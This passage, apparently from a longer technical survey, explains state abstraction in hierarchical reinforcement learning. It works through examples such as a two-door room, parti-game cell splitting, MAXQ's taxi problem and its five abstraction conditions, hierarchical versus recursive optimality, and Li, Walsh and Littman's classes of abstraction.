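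The agent learned some wrong moves. On the right-hand side of the barrier, for example, it went north from one square where going south would have been better. Dayan and Hinton attribute such mistakes to how the maze is divided. A manager gives one order for a whole block, and an order that suits most squares in the block may not suit all of them.

A detour costs only a few steps, but Dayan and Hinton warned that details hidden from the upper levels "can render the problem insoluble".

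### Two doors into one room

Suppose a robot starts in a lobby and has to reach a desk in the next room. A wall divides the room into a west half and an east half, each with its own door, and the desk is in the east half. The west door is 5 steps from the lobby, the east door is 10, and the desk is 5 steps beyond the east door. The manager's summary has only three states: "lobby", "room" and "desk".

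During exploration the robot enters the room ten times, nine of them by the east door. Each time, the manager orders "go to the desk". The robot succeeds on those nine visits and gets stuck at the wall on the other visit, so the manager learns that the order works with probability 0.9.

Both doors lead to the same abstract state, so the manager rates the nearer one higher. With a reward of 1 at the desk and γ = 0.99, the west door has an estimated value of 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or 0.81, and the east door 0.9 × 0.99¹⁵, or 0.77. The manager therefore chooses the west door every time and never succeeds, while always using the east door would have earned 0.86.

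More experience doesn't correct the plan. After 80 further failures, the estimated chance of success falls to 9 in 90, or 0.1. This lowers the value of both doors in the same proportion, to about 0.090 for the west and 0.086 for the east, so the west door still looks better. The error persists because the manager values each door by the abstract state it leads to, as Q-learning and most planners do. A manager that instead recorded how whole trips through each door ended would soon learn that the doors lead to different outcomes.

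The 0.9 was an accurate average of the manager's experience, but it depended on how the robot had behaved. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the general rule as

$$T_\phi(z' \mid a, z) = \sum_{x \in z} w(x)\, \sum_{x' \in z'} T(x' \mid a, x)$$

Here *z* and *z′* are abstract states, *x* and *x′* are ground states inside them, *a* is an action and *T* is the true probability of moving from *x* to *x′*. The weight *w(x)* is the share of visits to *z* that the agent spends in *x*. In the example, the weights were 0.9 for the east half and 0.1 for the west half, so the manager's estimate was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The new plan changed the weights to 0 and 1.

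Allen and colleagues give an example with four ground states, two of which share an abstract state. If the agent acts at random, one action taken from the shared state appears to have a 0.5 chance of leading to a particular next state. But the world is deterministic, and anyone who knew how the agent had reached the shared state could predict the result with certainty. They add that when a policy changes during learning, this mismatch can lead an algorithm to make arbitrarily many mistakes, even if the number would be bounded with the full state. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related point: because the weights can vary, one summary is compatible with many models of the world at the manager's level.

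So far a good fixed rule exists, which is to enter by the east door and go to the desk, but the manager fails to find it. If the robot starts in the west half of the room, no fixed rule works. The robot has to go back to the lobby, enter by the east door and go to the desk, so the manager must give two different orders in the state "room", first "go back" and later "go to the desk". If the manager always gives the first order, the robot leaves the room before it reaches the desk, and if it always gives the second, the robot stays at the wall. The worker could easily carry out this three-part trip, but the summary makes the task unsolvable.

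### Splitting states where they mislead

Dayan and Hinton suggested combining their design with a system from Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that would detect such cases and use finer states there. The paper they cite, *Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, is mostly about something else and mentions dividing the state space only as a promising avenue. The method that fits the description is parti-game, which Moore and Atkeson describe in full in *The Parti-game Algorithm for Variable Resolution Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional State-spaces* (1995).

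The first example is a maze with the same flaw as the two-door room. It has six square cells in two rows, with the start in the middle of the bottom row, the goal in the top right corner and a barrier near the bottom right. The robot can reach the bottom right cell from 65% of the points in the starting cell by heading for the bottom right cell's centre. It can then go on to the goal from 91% of the points in the bottom right cell.

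A planner that treats these shares as chances of success calculates that the trip will take an average of 1/0.65 + 1/0.91 = 2.64 attempts, so it chooses this over a safe route of four moves the other way round. But the robot always enters the right-hand cell on the wrong side of the barrier, among the 9% of points from which it can't go on. The planner also treats each attempt as independent, but a robot stuck against a barrier will still be there on the next attempt.

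Moore and Atkeson replace the average with the worst case. Their planner assumes that after it picks an action, an adversary chooses the least helpful of the possible outcomes. The number of moves from cell *i* to the goal is then

$$J(i) = 1 + \min_{k}\; \max_{j \in O(i,k)} J(j)$$

where *k* is the neighbouring cell the robot heads for and *O(i,k)* is the set of cells in which it might end up. The goal has *J* = 0, and an infinite *J* marks a losing cell, from which the adversary can keep the robot away from the goal forever. In the six-cell maze, this picks the safe route.

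Worst-case planning can be far too pessimistic, because a small obstacle in one corner may make a whole cell a losing one. Parti-game reduces this problem by counting only the outcomes the robot has experienced and assuming that untried moves will work. When the robot is in a losing cell, the algorithm halves the cells on both sides of the border between losing cells and the rest. If a route to the goal exists, the gap that the coarse cells hid must lie somewhere along that border. Splitting the robot's own cell may achieve nothing if losing cells surround it.

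In the two-door room, one failed attempt to reach the desk would turn "room" into a losing state. The algorithm would then split the room because it borders the desk. If the split separates the east and west halves, the planner can distinguish the east half, which leads to the desk, from the west half, which doesn't. The manager then has one more state, and the rest of the building stays divided as coarsely as before.

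Parti-game can use far fewer cells than a uniform grid. It needed seven trials and ended with 85 cells when moving a simulated snake-like arm with nine joints past a barrier. Even the coarsest useful uniform grid, which cuts each joint's range in two, has 2⁹ = 512 cells. Moore and Atkeson tried that grid, and the system got stuck and eventually classified the problem as "insoluble". When they let the algorithm refine every cell equally, it ran out of memory.

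Parti-game assumes that the same action from the same state always has the same result. The designer must also supply a simple controller that can head for a neighbouring cell. The algorithm only handles tasks where the goal is to reach a region, and it doesn't guarantee the best route. Randomness is the hardest problem, because when one order has several outcomes, the algorithm can't distinguish a cell that is too coarse from an unpredictable world. Moore and Atkeson added substantial noise in some experiments and the system still didn't get stuck, but they acknowledge that over unlimited trials it could keep splitting cells forever.

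### Remembering where the agent came from

The two-door manager could also remember which way the robot entered. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) uses a grid divided into three blocks, in which the chance of getting from the first block to the third depends heavily on where the agent entered the first. The manager's model uses the previous block as well as the current one, which makes it a second-order Markov decision process.

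Remembering the previous room adds relatively few states. If each of 20 rooms adjoins three others, the manager has 60 combinations of present and previous room to consider instead of 20 rooms. Whether this helps depends on the layout. If the west door opened from a corridor and the east door from the lobby, the manager could tell from the previous room which half the robot was in. In the example, both doors open from the lobby, so the previous room is the same either way. The manager would have to remember its last order or treat the two ends of the lobby as separate states.

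One step of memory may also be too little. In Allen and colleagues' four-state example, the agent can repeat an action any number of times without leaving the shared abstract state, and to predict what happens next, it has to remember where it was before the first repetition. Cipollone and colleagues avoid this problem by using options that end only when the agent leaves its block, so the previous state is always a different block. They leave out earlier blocks because these matter much less and would make the model cumbersome.

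A designer can also choose regions so that the manager needs no memory. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the upper level generally has the Markov property only if every option has identical transition probabilities and rewards from all the states in a region. It therefore proposes using bottlenecks, such as doorways, as the regions. A robot in a narrow doorway has few possible positions, so the manager loses little by ignoring which one it is in. Dietterich uses a similar idea in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, where "funnel" actions take the agent from many possible states to a few. In the example, if the two doorways were separate states, the manager would learn a success rate of 1 from one doorway and 0 from the other.

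### Orders the worker can't carry out

A manager that observes the full state can still set subgoals the worker cannot reach. Many current systems let the manager choose any point in space as a subgoal and reward the worker for getting close to it. If the point is inside a wall or too far away, the worker keeps failing and gets little useful feedback.

Luo, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* that most earlier methods let one level dominate. When the manager sets subgoals that the worker must follow, the worker may be unable to reach them. The agent may never get far from its starting point if the manager instead adapts its subgoals to whatever the worker already does.

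Their method, BrHPO, measures how well each order went by a single ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{distance to the subgoal at the end}}{\text{distance to the subgoal at the start}}$$

The ratio *R* is the worker's final distance from its subgoal divided by its starting distance, so a lower value is better. A worker that starts 10 metres away and ends 3 metres away scores 0.3, while one that starts 5 metres away and ends 2 metres away scores 0.4. A high *R* reduces the worker's reward. The manager still estimates its Q-values from the environment's reward alone, but its policy updates also favour a lower *R*.

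The ratio doesn't record the route the worker took, which suits a design that hides such details from the manager. However, it can mislead a manager whose summary omits something important. If a robot can reach the kitchen only with a well-charged battery and the summary omits the battery, the average ratio for "go to the kitchen" will depend on how often the robot happened to set out well charged, which is the same problem as in the two-door example.

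Luo and colleagues tested BrHPO on simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks against four other hierarchical methods and one non-hierarchical method. It learned faster and reached higher success rates overall. Removing either penalty alone hurt performance, but removing the manager's hurt it more, so in these tests choosing reachable subgoals mattered more than pushing the worker harder towards them.

The manager ignored what the worker could do when the weight on the manager's penalty was too small, and explored too little when the weight was too large. The lack of exploration makes sense given the formula, because a subgoal at the agent's present position counts as perfectly reachable, with a ratio of 0.

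Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward lost compared with the best hierarchy, and the bound shrinks as *R* falls. However, it is too loose to explain the results. With γ = 0.99 and orders that last 10 steps, the bound is more than 70,000 times the largest single-step reward, even if *R* is 0 and both levels have the best possible policies. If rewards are never negative, no agent can lose more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method. The method also needs a meaningful distance to the subgoal, so it doesn't suit workers that learn only whether they succeeded.

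### A worker that keeps changing

When the same order produces different results, the cause may be chance, a detail the manager doesn't see, or a change in the worker. Averaging over more trips reduces the effect of chance, while accounting for a hidden detail requires finer states or memory. If the worker has changed, the old records no longer describe what the order does, even if more detail is added to them.

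For example, when told to "go to the kitchen", the parcel robot might end up in the corridor after 40 steps in its first week, but reach the kitchen in 15 steps a month later. Many learning systems store and reuse past experience, so the manager would keep learning from the first week's failures. Klissarov and colleagues point out that the same problem affects any record of where an option can start. If the agent classifies the post room as a bad place to start a trip to the kitchen, that judgment reflects the worker's ability at the time of the trip.

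Two common repairs change the labels on old records. Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) rewrites the record as if the manager had ordered whatever the worker achieved, so the failed trip becomes a successful order to go to the corridor. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as "pretending" that the worker is already optimal. The new label matches where the robot went, but the recorded number of steps may be wrong for an optimal worker, since a trained robot wouldn't need 40 steps to get to the corridor. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) gives the example of two workers that reach the same place but collect rewards of 1 and 10 on the way, a difference that relabeling doesn't remove.

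HIRO, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the original order with the one that would best explain the recorded movements if the current worker had made them. This works with more general rewards. But the record then trains the manager's value estimate for the substitute order and provides no direct information about the original, "go to the kitchen", whose current value the manager may need.

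Klissarov and colleagues also discuss a simpler remedy, training the parts separately. If the worker learns first and then stops changing, the manager has a fixed target. But a fixed worker can't learn a skill it turns out to need, as happened with the simulated ant that had learned to walk but not to jump.

Both levels can also learn at once if one changes much more slowly than the other. In *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Manenti and Iannelli (2025) prove that a version of feudal Q-learning then converges and that its Q-values stay finite during learning. The proof requires finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards, and policies that change smoothly with the Q-values. The algorithm converges to an equilibrium in which each level does the best it can given the other's policy, though the two might do better by changing together. Their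 manager sees the full state, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where a wall is hidden from it.

### Avoiding uncertain subgoals

In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) try to keep the manager from giving orders with unpredictable results. In their example, a worker sometimes gets through a narrow doorway but reliably reaches a nearby hallway junction. Both subgoals are reachable, but the manager prefers the junction because it can rely on that result when planning.

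The method, Stable Subgoal Selection, trains a neural network to predict where the worker will be after a fixed number of steps, given its present state and subgoal. The network predicts a spread of possible end points, which can form separate clusters, as when a push might either move a block into place or jam it. The manager's penalty grows with the spread. Srivastava and Jerath build the penalty from differences between successive subgoals that are meant to cancel out over an episode, so that it speeds up learning without changing which plan is best. If this works as intended, a manager with enough experience would still choose the doorway whenever it was worth the risk.

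They tested the method on a simulated four-legged ant, with five training runs per task. They compared it with HIRO and with HRAC, which restricts the manager to subgoals the worker could reach in a set number of steps. The table shows average success rates and standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall: push a block into a gap and cross it | 37% ± 5 | 6% ± 6 | 0% |
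| Ant Push: move a block out of the way | 19% ± 11 | 13% ± 10 | 18% ± 18 |
| Ant Maze: walk through a maze | 83% ± 2 | 79% ± 7 | 83% ± 4 |

The advantage is clear only in Ant Fall, where a badly placed block permanently ruins the attempt. The differences in Ant Push are well within the errors. One successful run and four complete failures would produce HRAC's 18% ± 18. In Ant Maze, where walking has predictable results, the penalty made no real difference.

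A small spread also doesn't mean that the worker reached its subgoal. In the two-door room, a robot that always enters by the west door and heads for the desk ends up at the same wall every time. The spread is close to zero, so the penalty doesn't push the manager to try the other door. Srivastava and Jerath mention another measure they could have used, how far the worker ends up from its subgoal, which would detect this failure.

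## Exact conditions for ignoring part of the state

Dietterich objected that feudal learning hid the state "in an unsafe way" and had no proof that it would converge. His own method, MAXQ, keeps the idea that each level should ignore most of the state, but allows it only where the ignored part meets one of five conditions. Learning then converges to the same policy as it would with the full state.

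### A taxi on 25 squares

His main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Four squares are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one of the four and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. Each action has a penalty of 1, an illegal attempt to pick up or put down has a penalty of 10, and a delivery has a reward of 20 and ends the trial. Rewards are not discounted, so the penalty for each action is what makes a faster delivery score higher.

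The full state consists of the taxi's square (25 possibilities), the passenger's position (5, counting the inside of the taxi) and the destination (4), which makes 500 states. There are six actions, so an ordinary "flat" Q-learner has to learn 3,000 Q-values.

MAXQ requires the designer to divide the job into tasks. The top task, Root, can call Get or Put. Get brings the passenger aboard by calling Navigate and Pickup, and Put delivers the passenger by calling Navigate and Putdown. Navigate uses the four moves to drive to one of the four marked squares. Each task has a rule for when it ends. Get, for instance, ends once the passenger is aboard. A middle task such as Get is a worker for Root and a manager for Navigate.

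### Splitting each value in two

MAXQ splits the Q-value of every choice into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,j) = V(j,s) + C(i,s,j)$$

Here *i* is the task that makes the choice, *s* is the state and *j* is the task or action it calls. *V(j,s)* is the expected reward while *j* runs. *C(i,s,j)*, the completion function, is the expected reward from when *j* ends until *i* ends. If *j* is a single action, *V(j,s)* is its immediate reward. If *j* is a longer task, *V(j,s)* is the Q-value of the choice that *j* makes in *s*, and that Q-value splits in the same way.

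*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich's longer paper on the method, works through a case. The taxi is one move from the passenger, who is at red and wants to go to blue, seven moves further on. The whole trip takes ten actions and earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ stores this as four numbers:

- −1 for the move itself
- 0 for the rest of Navigate, which ends with that move
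- −1 for the rest of Get, which is one Pickup
- 12 for the rest of Root, which is 20 minus seven moves and a Putdown

Each of these depends on only part of the state. A move gives a reward of -1 wherever the taxi is. The 12 depends on red and blue, but not on where the taxi was when it set out for the passenger. A flat learner adds everything into a single Q-value that depends on the whole state, so it can't ignore any part of it.

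The split also gives a manager value estimates from the levels below. Root's own table can leave out the taxi's square because the lower tasks use the square to calculate *V(Get,s)* and pass the result up to Root. In feudal Q-learning, each manager used only its own table and received no such estimates. Dietterich reports that MAXQ did better on Dayan and Hinton's task for this reason.

By itself, though, the split makes learning harder. If every task uses the full state, MAXQ has 14,000 values to learn, more than four times as many as the flat learner. Navigate accounts for 8,000 of them (500 states × 4 targets × 4 moves).

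### The five conditions

Subtask irrelevance lets a whole task ignore some variables. Let *x* stand for the variables the task keeps and *y* for those it ignores, with *x′* and *y′* their values when the called task *j* ends, after *N* steps. The condition is

$$P^{\pi}(x', y', N \mid x, y, j) = P^{\pi}(x', N \mid x, j)\cdot P^{\pi}(y' \mid y, j)$$

where π is the policy of the tasks below. In words, the ignored variables have no influence on what happens to the kept ones or on how long it takes. They must also have no influence on the reward, so *V(j,s)* has to be the same in any two states that differ only in *y*.

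The condition must hold for every policy that the lower tasks might follow, as long as those policies ignore *y* too. Dietterich proves that there is no need to check each policy. The condition holds if *y* is not involved in the single actions under the task, or in the stopping rules and internal rewards of the tasks in between.

In the taxi problem, the passenger's position and destination have no effect on driving to a given square, so Navigate can ignore both. This leaves 25 squares × 4 targets × 4 moves = 400 values instead of 8,000. The parcel robot's door does not meet the condition, because the room where the robot ends up (*x′*) depends on whether the kitchen door is open (*y*).

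Leaf irrelevance concerns only the immediate reward of a single action. The taxi's moves always give a reward of -1, so each needs one stored value instead of 500. Pickup and Putdown need two values each, one for legal attempts and one for illegal attempts. This condition is easier to meet because the ignored variables may affect where the action leads, as long as they don't change its average reward.

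Result distribution irrelevance applies to funnel actions, which lead from many states to a few. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's square, wherever the taxi started. The rest of Root's job is the same for all 25 starting squares, so Root needs 16 completion values for Get (four pick-up squares times four destinations) instead of 500.

This condition usually fails under discounting. Suppose the rest of the job is worth 12 when the passenger gets in. With γ = 0.99, it is worth 11.76 at the start of Get if the taxi needs 2 steps to finish Get, and 10.85 if it needs 10. The taxi ends up on the same square either way, but the value depends on how far away it started, so Root can't ignore the starting square. Dietterich concludes that MAXQ is less effective with discounting. A designer who can replace the discount with a small penalty per step, as in the taxi problem, can still use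 this form of abstraction.

The other two conditions, termination and shielding, depend on the structure of the task hierarchy. Termination applies when the end of a called task always completes the task that called it. Root is complete once Put has delivered the passenger, so the completion value is 0 and doesn't need to be stored. Shielding applies to states in which a task can never run because it, or some task above it on every path, has already ended. Put counts as ended whenever the passenger isn't in the taxi, so Root needs no completion values for Put in those states. Together, the two conditions remove all 500 of Root's completion values for Put.

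| Values to learn | Full state | With abstraction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the four moves | 2,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
| Reward of Pickup and Putdown | 1,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
| Rest of Navigate after a move | 8,000 | 400 | Subtask irrelevance |
| Rest of Get after Navigate | 500 | 4 | Subtask and result distribution irrelevance |
| Rest of Get after Pickup | 500 | 100 | Subtask irrelevance |
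| Rest of Put after Navigate | 500 | 4 | Subtask and result distribution irrelevance |
| Rest of Put after Putdown | 500 | 100 | Subtask irrelevance |
| Rest of Root after Get | 500 | 16 | Result distribution irrelevance |
| Rest of Root after Put | 500 | 0 | Termination and shielding |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

The total of 632 is about a fifth of what the flat learner needs. To achieve this reduction, the designer had to know some general facts about the problem, such as that passengers don't affect steering, but didn't need to know the solution.

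### What the convergence theorem promises

Dietterich proved that his learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges with probability 1 to the recursively optimal policy, in which each task does the best it can given how the tasks below it behave, even when all levels learn at once. The agent must keep trying every action while gradually shifting towards the best ones, and its exploration must not depend on the ignored variables. It must break ties between equally good actions in a fixed order, because two routes that are equally good for a worker may leave the manager in different situations.

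Under Dietterich's conditions, every ground state inside an abstract state gives the same figure, so their average does not depend on the weights. The room with two doors lacked this property, so the manager's estimate depended on weights that changed with the plan.

The theorem doesn't cover learning speed, so Dietterich measured it on a harder version of the taxi problem. Moves went to one side with probability 0.2, and passengers changed their destination with probability 0.3 just after setting off. Over 100 runs, MAXQ-Q with abstraction reached the best performance possible within its hierarchy after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long to match it. Without abstraction, MAXQ-Q was slower than flat Q-learning.

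The flat learner eventually overtook the hierarchy, which was slow to respond when the passenger's destination changed. Dietterich fixed this by gradually shortening the time that a task could run before control returned to the top, until Root made a new choice after every action. The taxi then reached optimal performance. But the upper tasks then have to learn values for states in the middle of a trip, which they could otherwise skip.

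The savings from these conditions depend heavily on the problem. In a 10 × 10 maze with 12 landmarks, where the agent travels from landmark to landmark, MAXQ needs 12,760 values with the full state. If moves always succeed, abstraction cuts this to 6,171. If moves sometimes go astray, a trip may end somewhere other than its landmark, which weakens the funnel effect, and the conditions permit a reduction only to 12,361. A larger maze with many obstacles had essentially no irrelevant variables to remove. MAXQ needed 52,043 values there, while flat Q-learning needed fewer than 16,704, but MAXQ still learned about ten times faster.

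A variable can also fail the conditions even when it seems irrelevant to a subtask. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit, and running out incurs a penalty of 20 and ends the trial. Navigate can't ignore fuel, even though Root decides when to visit the filling station, because the penalty arrives during a move. If Navigate's state left out fuel, the same move from the same state would sometimes incur the penalty and sometimes not, so its values would never be consistent.

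Dietterich's solution is to have the designer divide the reward. Each move still has a reward of −1, but Root receives the penalty for running out of fuel, so Navigate can ignore fuel. The division doesn't make the driving worse here, because the shortest route also uses the least fuel. Dietterich found it easy to divide the reward in all the problems he had studied, but left automating the division to future research.

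### The wrong door

A recursively optimal policy can still be poor. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal outside in as few steps as possible. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. A worker told only to leave the room takes the near door because that takes fewer steps. Even though the manager acts optimally from there, the trip takes 15 steps instead of 9.

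Each level's policy is optimal for its own task, so the 15-step policy is recursively optimal. The hierarchically optimal policy, the best that the hierarchy allows, takes 9 steps. The difference arises because the worker has no information about each door's value to the manager, not because of insufficient training or a manager that can't distinguish between places.

According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because they worked with tasks that could end in only one place. Each of the taxi's Navigate tasks also has only one possible end point. The robot's designer could likewise replace "leave the room" with two orders, one for each door. The manager would then have one more order to learn about, but it could learn to choose the far door.

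Another solution is to give the worker an internal reward that depends on where it ends up. If the reward is −12 at the near door and −4 at the far door, the worker compares −3 − 12 = −15 with −5 − 4 = −9 and correctly chooses the far door. But the designer needs to know those values in advance, which means knowing much of the solution. Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves the whole problem, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to the hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the problem without a hierarchy.

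Badly chosen stopping rules can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal, not just waste steps. In a similar example with two rooms, Dietterich considers a task for the second room that counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most positions, a door is closer than the goal. So even though the robot performs each task optimally, it enters the second room to complete its first task, returns to the first room to complete its second, and repeats this forever.

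The values of the doors also depend on the goal. If the goal may be any of 50 desks, the better door varies from desk to desk, so a worker needs the goal desk in its state to always take the better one. It then has up to 50 times as many situations to learn, and it can't reuse what it learned for one desk at another. Dietterich therefore sees a direct trade-off, in which methods that seek hierarchical optimality generally need the full state inside each task, while methods that accept recursive optimality can hide most of it. He preferred to start with recursive optimality and relax the hiding where it hurt performance.

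### Telling the worker what each exit is worth

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) showed that the trade-off is less strict than that, achieving substantial abstraction while keeping hierarchical optimality. In their approach, the designer writes a partial program in an extended version of Lisp and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best way of filling in those choices. On two variants of the taxi problem, their agent learned better policies faster and could transfer skills from one problem to another.

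Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how the method works and extend it. The Q-value now has three parts:

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_r(\omega,u) + Q_c(\omega,u) + Q_e(\omega,u)$$

Here ω is the state of the world together with the program's current position, and *u* is the choice. *Q_r* is the reward while *u* runs, and *Q_c* is the reward from then until the current task ends. These correspond to MAXQ's *V* and *C*. The new term, *Q_e*, is all the reward after the task ends. The three parts are −1, −2 and −12 for a first step towards the near door, and −1, −4 and −4 for a first step towards the far door. The totals are −15 and −9, so the worker takes the far door.

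*Q_e* is hard to learn because it covers the whole future. For a taxi that serves many passengers, it includes the income from all the later ones, so it may depend on almost every variable. What makes abstraction possible is that the worker only has to rank its choices. If

$$Q(\omega,u) = Q_1(\omega,u) + Q_2(\omega)$$

then *Q₂* adds the same amount to every choice, and the worker can drop it without changing which choice is best. When a task can end in only one way, as Navigate does in the basic taxi problem, *Q_e* is the same for every move and the worker can ignore it. This explains why MAXQ loses nothing on such tasks.

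When a task can end in several ways, Marthi and colleagues have the manager pass down the value of each possible ending. The worker learns how its choices affect the probability of each ending, and averages the values weighted by those probabilities. The robot in the room needs two numbers, −12 and −4, and no map of the building. If the goal moves to another desk, the manager sends two different numbers and the worker's knowledge of the room still applies. This gives up part of reward hiding, since the worker's choices now depend on how useful its result is to the manager, but most of the state remains hidden from it.

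In general, the worker needs to consider only variables that matter to the manager and that the worker's choices affect. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares. The driver's future income depends on the stock market, but the driver can ignore the market while driving because no choice of route affects it.

Cases are harder when a small effect spreads to other parts of the state. Suppose heavy traffic brings a toll, and traffic changes every minute. The choice of passenger then affects the traffic at the end of the trip, because traffic has more time to change during a longer trip. The worker can learn how long each trip takes and where it ends, then combine this with general knowledge of how traffic changes over time, so it doesn't have to learn how each choice affects traffic.

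Even this has limits. Suppose the driver will soon reach a fork between a slow, safe road and a fast mountain road with cliffs. Traffic has no direct effect on driving, but if it is getting heavier, the fast road may be worth taking to avoid the toll. Current traffic therefore affects which road the driver will take, and so when and where the trip ends. Marthi and colleagues see no way to handle such cases exactly while keeping the worker's knowledge compact.

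They compared the approaches on a 6 × 6 grid with two waiting passengers, who varied in generosity. A recursively optimal learner learned a slightly worse policy than the hierarchically optimal ones. It was too willing to drive generous passengers to remote places, because it ignored where the taxi would be afterwards. They also added a traffic variable with ten levels that trips didn't affect. An agent that tried to predict traffic had difficulty learning which passenger to choose, while one that left traffic out learned as quickly as before.

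### Five levels of strictness

State abstractions differ in how much of the original problem they preserve. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts previously proposed abstractions into five kinds. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, summarises the scheme and its guarantees. The table orders the kinds from strictest to loosest.

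| Two states may share an abstract state if they have the same... | Is a plan made with the summary optimal? | Does Q-learning with the summary find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| rewards and probabilities of reaching each abstract state, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Q-values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q-values under the best policy, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| best action, with the same value | Yes | Yes, although the Q-values may never settle if the agent's behaviour keeps changing |
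| best action | Not always | Not always |

To see how the last three rows differ, suppose the kitchen route is worth 0.86 and the corridor 0.84 in one situation. The third kind allows merging this situation only with others where the values are also 0.86 and 0.84. The fourth also allows merging it with one where they are 0.86 and 0.70, because the best route and its value are the same. The fifth also allows 0.60 and 0.50, because the kitchen route is still best.

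Looser kinds of abstraction can merge more states. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter. The third kind has to keep three of the four variables, the fourth keeps only the two coordinates of the agent's position, and the fifth keeps only one coordinate. Standard planning methods produce a worse policy with just that coordinate, so the fourth kind gives the smallest summary that still guarantees an optimal plan.

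Dietterich's subtask irrelevance is near the strict end of this scale, because it requires the transitions and rewards themselves to be unaffected. But it applies to one task at a time, so MAXQ can remove the passenger's destination from the Navigate subtask. None of the five kinds could remove the destination altogether from a flat learner's state, because it matters to the taxi's problem as a whole.

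### A summary that can express the best policy but not teach it

It may seem odd that the fifth kind can fail. If the best action is the same in all the states that share a summary, an agent that sees only the summary has everything it needs to act perfectly. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, call this policy irrelevance. Some variables are policy irrelevant at a state *s* if one action *a* is optimal in every state *s′* that matches *s* on the remaining variables:

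$$\exists a \;\; \forall s' \;\; \forall a' : \quad Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a')$$

Here *Q\** is the Q-value under the best policy.

They give a small example of why this isn't enough for learning. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between a solid and a dashed arrow. At the first choice, solid earns 0 and leads to a good state, while dashed earns 1 and leads to a bad state. In the good state, either arrow earns 3. In the bad state, solid earns 0 and dashed earns 1. Choosing solid and then dashed is optimal, for a total of 3.

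Now suppose the summary merges the good state and the bad state. It can still express the best plan, because the dashed arrow is a best choice in both. But at the first choice, both arrows now seem to lead to the same place. If the agent assigns that place a value *v*, the solid arrow appears to be worth 0 + *v* and the dashed arrow 1 + *v*. The agent therefore chooses the dashed arrow both times, for a total of 2. More experience changes *v*, but the dashed arrow always looks better by 1. The earlier robot chose the nearer of two doors for the same reason, since both doors led to one abstract state.

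The failure comes from learning values. An agent that instead tried out whole policies and compared their totals would find that solid and then dashed earns 3. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search directly among policies may still work with this kind of summary.

Jong and Stone instead confine the abstraction to options. An option may start wherever certain variables seem irrelevant, and its policy ignores those variables while it runs. The option ends when the agent leaves that region, or at random with probability 0.01 per step, so the agent can escape a bad abstraction. The upper level still has access to the full state and can choose single actions as well as options. If ignoring a variable hurts performance in some state, the option gets a low Q-value there and the agent learns not to use it.

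In this design, only the worker lacks full information. It doesn't need a goal of its own, because when an option ends, it receives the upper level's value estimate for the state it has reached. This estimate is much like the exit values passed down in Marthi and colleagues' method.

The safeguard mattered because Jong and Stone found their abstractions by running statistical tests on 25 runs of Q-learning, and some of the results were wrong. The tests correctly identified the passenger's destination as irrelevant until the passenger is aboard. They also identified the taxi's north-south position as irrelevant when it is in the rightmost column with a passenger aboard. That is usually true, since the taxi should usually head west, but not if the passenger is going to the green square in the top right corner.

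Jong and Stone then applied the abstractions, mistakes included, to 10 × 10 taxi grids with new obstacles. The agent with the options reached an optimal policy much faster than one without, even though it had more values to learn in total. The 25 preliminary runs had taken about 75,000 steps each, so finding abstractions this way is worthwhile only if the agent will reuse them on other problems.

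These conditions are exact, so a summary that narrowly fails one gets no guarantee from it. The parcel robot that couldn't see the kitchen door fails the condition for even the loosest of the five kinds, because the best order depends on the door, yet it lost only about 0.01 of its reward. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* points out that exact abstractions cannot simplify a problem where no two situations are exactly alike, which is why later theorems bound how much reward an inexact summary can lose.

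## How much is lost when the conditions hold only approximately

A small difference between two situations can break an exact condition. With γ = 0.99, a position in the post room that is one step further from the desk is worth 1% less. None of the four kinds of abstraction that guarantee an optimal plan can then merge the two positions, even if the robot should do the same thing in both. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* describes a randomly generated problem with 100 states and three actions. No two states had identical Q-values, so a rule that merged only exact matches removed no states. Finding exact matches also often requires solving the whole problem first, which defeats the purpose of abstraction.

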